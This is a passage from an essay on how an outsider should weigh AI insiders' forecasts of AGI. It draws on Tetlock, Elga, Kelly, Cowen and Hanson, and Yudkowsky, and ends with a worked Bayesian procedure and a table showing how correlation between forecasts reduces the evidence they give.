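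The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock also distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields, where they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. A hedgehog's clear and confident story also makes a better interview, which may be one reason famous experts tended to be less accurate.

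Aschenbrenner's essay is much like a hedgehog's forecast. It builds a bold story, with dates, on one main idea, that more computing brings more ability. But Tetlock found that hedgehogs predicted some dramatic changes that foxes missed, though they also raised many false alarms. A hedgehog with the right idea can forecast very well for years, as people who extrapolated the growth in computing have done with AI.

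Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. On AI, however, experts and superforecasters easily beat the public in the 2022 tournament. Tetlock's figures suggest a milder correction. If events a group called "certain" have happened three-quarters of the time, an outsider should read the group's "certain" as about 75%.

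### When to give way

An outsider may make all these discounts and still disagree with an insider who seems equally capable. Philosophers dispute how far the outsider should then move toward the insider's view.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give the opinion of someone they consider an equal, or "peer", the same weight as their own. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements that friend could conclude that the other had made about 70 mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion merely by disagreeing. The same reasoning applies to an AI insider who takes every disagreement as a sign that outsiders lack awareness.

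Opinions deserve equal weight only when they come from people who are equally likely to be right. Elga's general rule is that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself beforehand, setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question. For example, an outsider might expect an insider to be right in 90% of their disagreements about the next model's scores and 50% of those about its effect on employment.

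Elga also considers an adviser with excellent judgement who lacks something you know. His weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. If P is your probability, P′ is the adviser's and X is your extra information, then:

P(H, given that the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H, given X)

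A hospital manager may trust an AI researcher's forecast of what models will do, but also know how slowly hospitals buy software. The manager could use this rule to forecast when hospitals will use those models.

Critics of the equal weight view object that it would force people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial subject. Elga replies that people on opposite sides of such a subject rarely consider each other peers. Two friends who disagree about abortion have usually disagreed about souls, rights and medical ethics too, so each already thinks the other unreliable on such matters. This answers the objection but makes his view less useful here. People who expect AGI soon also tend to think that doubters misread benchmarks and underrate AI agents, and the doubters have their own complaints about them. Each camp can therefore dismiss the other without breaking Elga's rule. An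 outsider can choose between them only by checking their records on questions that have already resolved.

Kelly thinks that equal weight ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. You read it correctly and say 20%, but your peer misreads it and says 80%. Under equal weight you should both move to 50%, even though your reading was better. His next example is closer to the worry about insiders. Two peers have evidence that supports only 30%, but one says 70% and the other 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. Under the equal weight rule their confidence is now reasonable, though neither had a good reason for it.

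Kelly's alternative, the "total evidence view", is to count both the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently. He imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof. As more colleagues independently reject it, she should become less confident even though she is right, because she can't be sure she hasn't made a mistake. A few dissenters should not outweigh a proof, but enough independent ones can outweigh almost any argument.

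Defenders of equal weight reasonably reply that "trust the better reading" is hard advice to follow, because the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure of having read it correctly. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by keeping something close to the original rule. Brian Weatherson raises a difficulty for equal weight, which is itself a philosophical position. Its supporters know equally capable philosophers who reject it, so by their own rule they should become less sure of it.

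The two views lead to the same conclusion for an outsider who knows nothing about AI. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another says 80% can reasonably say 50%. The views differ for an outsider who has studied the trends, and Kelly's is the better guide in that case. That person shouldn't discard a careful reading of public data just because a confident insider disagrees, unless the insider may know something relevant that the public doesn't.

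In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson doubt that the two sides should still disagree after talking. They build on the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people cannot knowingly disagree if they would believe the same thing given the same information and each knows the other's opinion. Suppose John says a passing car was six years old, and Mary then says it was three. If Mary can predict that John's next estimate will still be above three, he probably isn't making full use of the information in her estimate.

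Cowen and Hanson think people disagree mainly because they assume, without evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people criticise this habit in others, Cowen and Hanson call most disagreements dishonest, though usually through self-deception rather than lying. Anyone who says that outsiders are oblivious, or that insiders believe their own hype, is open to this charge unless they have a track record to support the claim.

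The theorem applies only to people who start with the same prior beliefs. Two honest forecasters could disagree indefinitely if one began by thinking that trends usually last and the other that they usually break. Cowen and Hanson accept this, and admit that scholars disagree about which differences in priors are reasonable. They suggest disagreeing only with people who show more signs of self-deception than you do, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. But they warn that people who deceive themselves will pick whichever signs favour their own side.

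Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* that people should sometimes trust their own judgment over a consensus. He thinks institutions can be badly wrong when the people who run them gain little from being right. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he and some economists who wrote blogs believed was a serious mistake. He is much less willing to second-guess share prices, because anyone who spots a mistake there can profit from it. By this reasoning, an outsider is more justified in disagreeing with a survey of AI researchers than with the price of Nvidia's shares, because researchers whose answers were decades off lost nothing.

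Yudkowsky also objects to ignoring specific information about yourself. Many psychiatric patients have wrongly believed they were far more intelligent than any other human. If a superintelligent machine considered only that fact, it would have to conclude it was probably a patient too. Likewise, someone who has practised forecasting and kept score should take that practice into account, rather than assume they are only as good as anyone else who feels confident.

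A crank could say the same. Yudkowsky answers that no rule for thinking can stop people from misusing it. But in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warns that careless thinkers will find a broken institution every time they look for one, whether or not it is there. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), adds that people who claim to detect such failures ought to have decent evidence that they are above average.

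Yudkowsky's own behaviour fits that standard. He once spent months writing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised against, and the lesson failed. Afterwards he tried not to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He deferred to her more because of that result, even though her status at the time would have suggested trusting his judgment over hers.

### A weighing procedure

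An outsider can combine the track record and the discounts in one calculation:

1. Write down a precise claim about the group, and your odds on it, before looking at the group's record.
2. Choose the members by job, training or past scores, never by their beliefs about AGI.
3. Collect all their dated forecasts, including the failures, and estimate how many other people were making similar ones.
4. For each resolved forecast, divide the probability of the result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.
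5. Multiply these ratios together, and reduce the product to allow for correlation.
6. Multiply your starting odds by the reduced figure.
7. Decide how likely the group's skill is to carry over to the question you care about.

The group's agreement and confidence have no steps of their own, because the outsider would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the claim is that a group of insiders forecasts AI progress better than a well-informed outsider who extends trends. The starting odds are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. All ten of the group's forecasts came true. Each had an 80% chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so each success has a likelihood ratio of 2.

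If the successes are independent, the combined ratio is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 9, a probability of 99%. If every pair of successes has a correlation of r, the ten count as only 10 ÷ (1 + 9r) independent successes, and the combined ratio is 2 raised to that number. This is an approximation, like the one that put the 2022 tournament's evidence between 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1.

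The last column adds two failures, each with a ratio of 20% to 60%, or one-third. The twelve forecasts therefore have a combined ratio of 1,024 ÷ 9, or about 114, before the reduction for correlation.

| Correlation between results | Independent successes | Combined ratio | Probability after ten successes | Probability after ten successes and two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 99% | 93% |
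| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 81% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 42% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 28% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18% | 14% |

After the same ten successes, the outsider can be nearly certain that the group has insight or still doubt it. In the bottom row, all the forecasts depend on a single fact, and 40% of groups with no insight would have the same perfect record. The starting odds also matter. Someone who assumed a correlation of 0.3 but began at even odds would reach 87% after ten successes instead of 42%.

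More successful forecasts of the same kind would add little evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, another 100 successes on related benchmarks would raise the probability only from 42% to 52%. Three successes on questions unrelated to the benchmarks or to one another would instead raise it to about 85%, if each again had a ratio of 2.

The last step is to apply the result to a forecast that nobody can check yet. Suppose the group gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, under a fixed definition, and the outsider would otherwise say 20%. With a 42% chance that the group has special insight, the outsider can mix the two forecasts:

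0.42 × 80% + 0.58 × 20% ≈ 45%

This assumes that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over fully to AGI. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, the group's forecast gets half the weight, 0.21, and the answer falls to about 33%. An outsider who treated the ten successes as independent and never asked whether the skill carried over would have said 79%.
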